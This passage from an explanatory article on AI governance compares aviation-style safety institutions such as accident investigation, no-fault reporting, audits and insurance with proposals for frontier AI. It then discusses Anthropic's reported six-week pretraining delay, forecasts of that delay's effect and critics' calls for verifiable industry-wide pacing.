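| Independent accident investigation | the NTSB | only where an existing agency is responsible, as with car crashes |
| No-fault incident reporting | NASA's confidential scheme for pilots | three states and the EU have passed laws requiring reports of some serious incidents |
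| Outside audits | audits of company accounts | largely voluntary |
| Compulsory insurance | cars and nuclear plants | not required |

Approval before sale would do most to reduce what companies lose by waiting, but it is hard to copy. Daniel Carpenter, who led the research on the FDA's deadlines, and Carson Ezell concluded in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that a simple version would fit frontier AI badly. Regulators would struggle to define the product, the possible harms are deeply uncertain, and many parties shape a model between its training and its use. Carpenter and Ezell expected better testing methods to ease some of these problems.

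In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a system modelled on the FAA. Outsiders would test every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Amodei thought the comparison with aircraft might no longer hold if the most powerful systems came to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material. By November, as Lifland quotes him, he also wanted governments to be able to block companies from training models or using them internally. An AI agency would need the power to question a developer's assumptions for itself, a power Congress strengthened at the FAA in 2020.

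Independent investigation may be the easiest remedy to transfer to AI, because it does not depend on a mature science and could help to create one. The NTSB investigates accidents without regulating or punishing anyone. It has already examined an AI failure in detail, but only because Uber's software was driving a car. Nobody has the same job for chatbots and agents. Because their failures leave no wreckage to examine, an investigator would need the legal power to see a developer's records.

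Investigators usually arrive after serious harm, but no-fault reporting catches near misses. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence, and the FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation. A similar scheme would suit AI companies that fear rivals will use their disclosures against them. As passed in 2025, California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident but offers no amnesty. It mostly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or reveal a catastrophic risk, so the Medicare breach probably would not have qualified.

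Outside audits of AI exist, but mostly on terms set by the developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts. Most assessors see only public information. When developers allow more access, they can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results, and an auditor paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient. The paper describes four levels of audit. The top two are not yet feasible, including the highest, at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Audits also have to be continuous, because a developer can change a model so often that an audit's conclusions may mislead within days or weeks.

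Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the US government is considering whether to give legal force to the voluntary White House accord, which includes outside audits.

Insurance premiums could make developers pay in advance for the risks they create. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that catastrophic AI risk is currently largely uninsured, because existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and cap each claim. The paper recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophes only, ideally from an insurer that the developers own together. Each developer would then have a financial reason to monitor the others' safety, since it would help pay for their disasters. However, no insurer has the data to price this risk well, and the $20 billion limit on cover would leave the worst losses uninsured.

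### Anthropic's six-week delay

Until such laws exist, restraint depends on the companies. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to projects such as alignment.

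Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. By contrast, Sam Altman said the break-in at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to stop training earlier in the year, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. Amodei's firm waited before anything had gone wrong, while de Havilland and McDonnell Douglas did not wait even after an accident. Its decision also shows that competition does not make delay impossible, at least for a firm near the front.

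Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Both sets of estimates below come from versions of the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent models would be.

| Measure | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |
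|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | no estimate |
| Each new model waits 14 days | full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| Each new model waits 60 days (60 to 90 in Lifland's case) | about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

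Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay, and his figure covers only the postponed run, not the transfer of staff. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because a six-week delay may erase much of one company's lead but barely change when dangerous AI arrives. A company acting alone may therefore give up much of its lead for little delay in dangerous AI, which is why the collective action problem is so hard to escape.

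Some critics want much more. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) assumes that there could be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. At 14 days each, the waits would add up to only 12 weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed earlier temporary slowdowns but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

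The harder part is verification, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a lab has slowed its research. The vaccine makers who pledged to wait for large trials had regulators to check their results. Anthropic has said that a pause would hold only if the leading labs all took part and could credibly show they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. It has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. They could in principle confirm a delay at Anthropic, but not at a rival that had not let them in.
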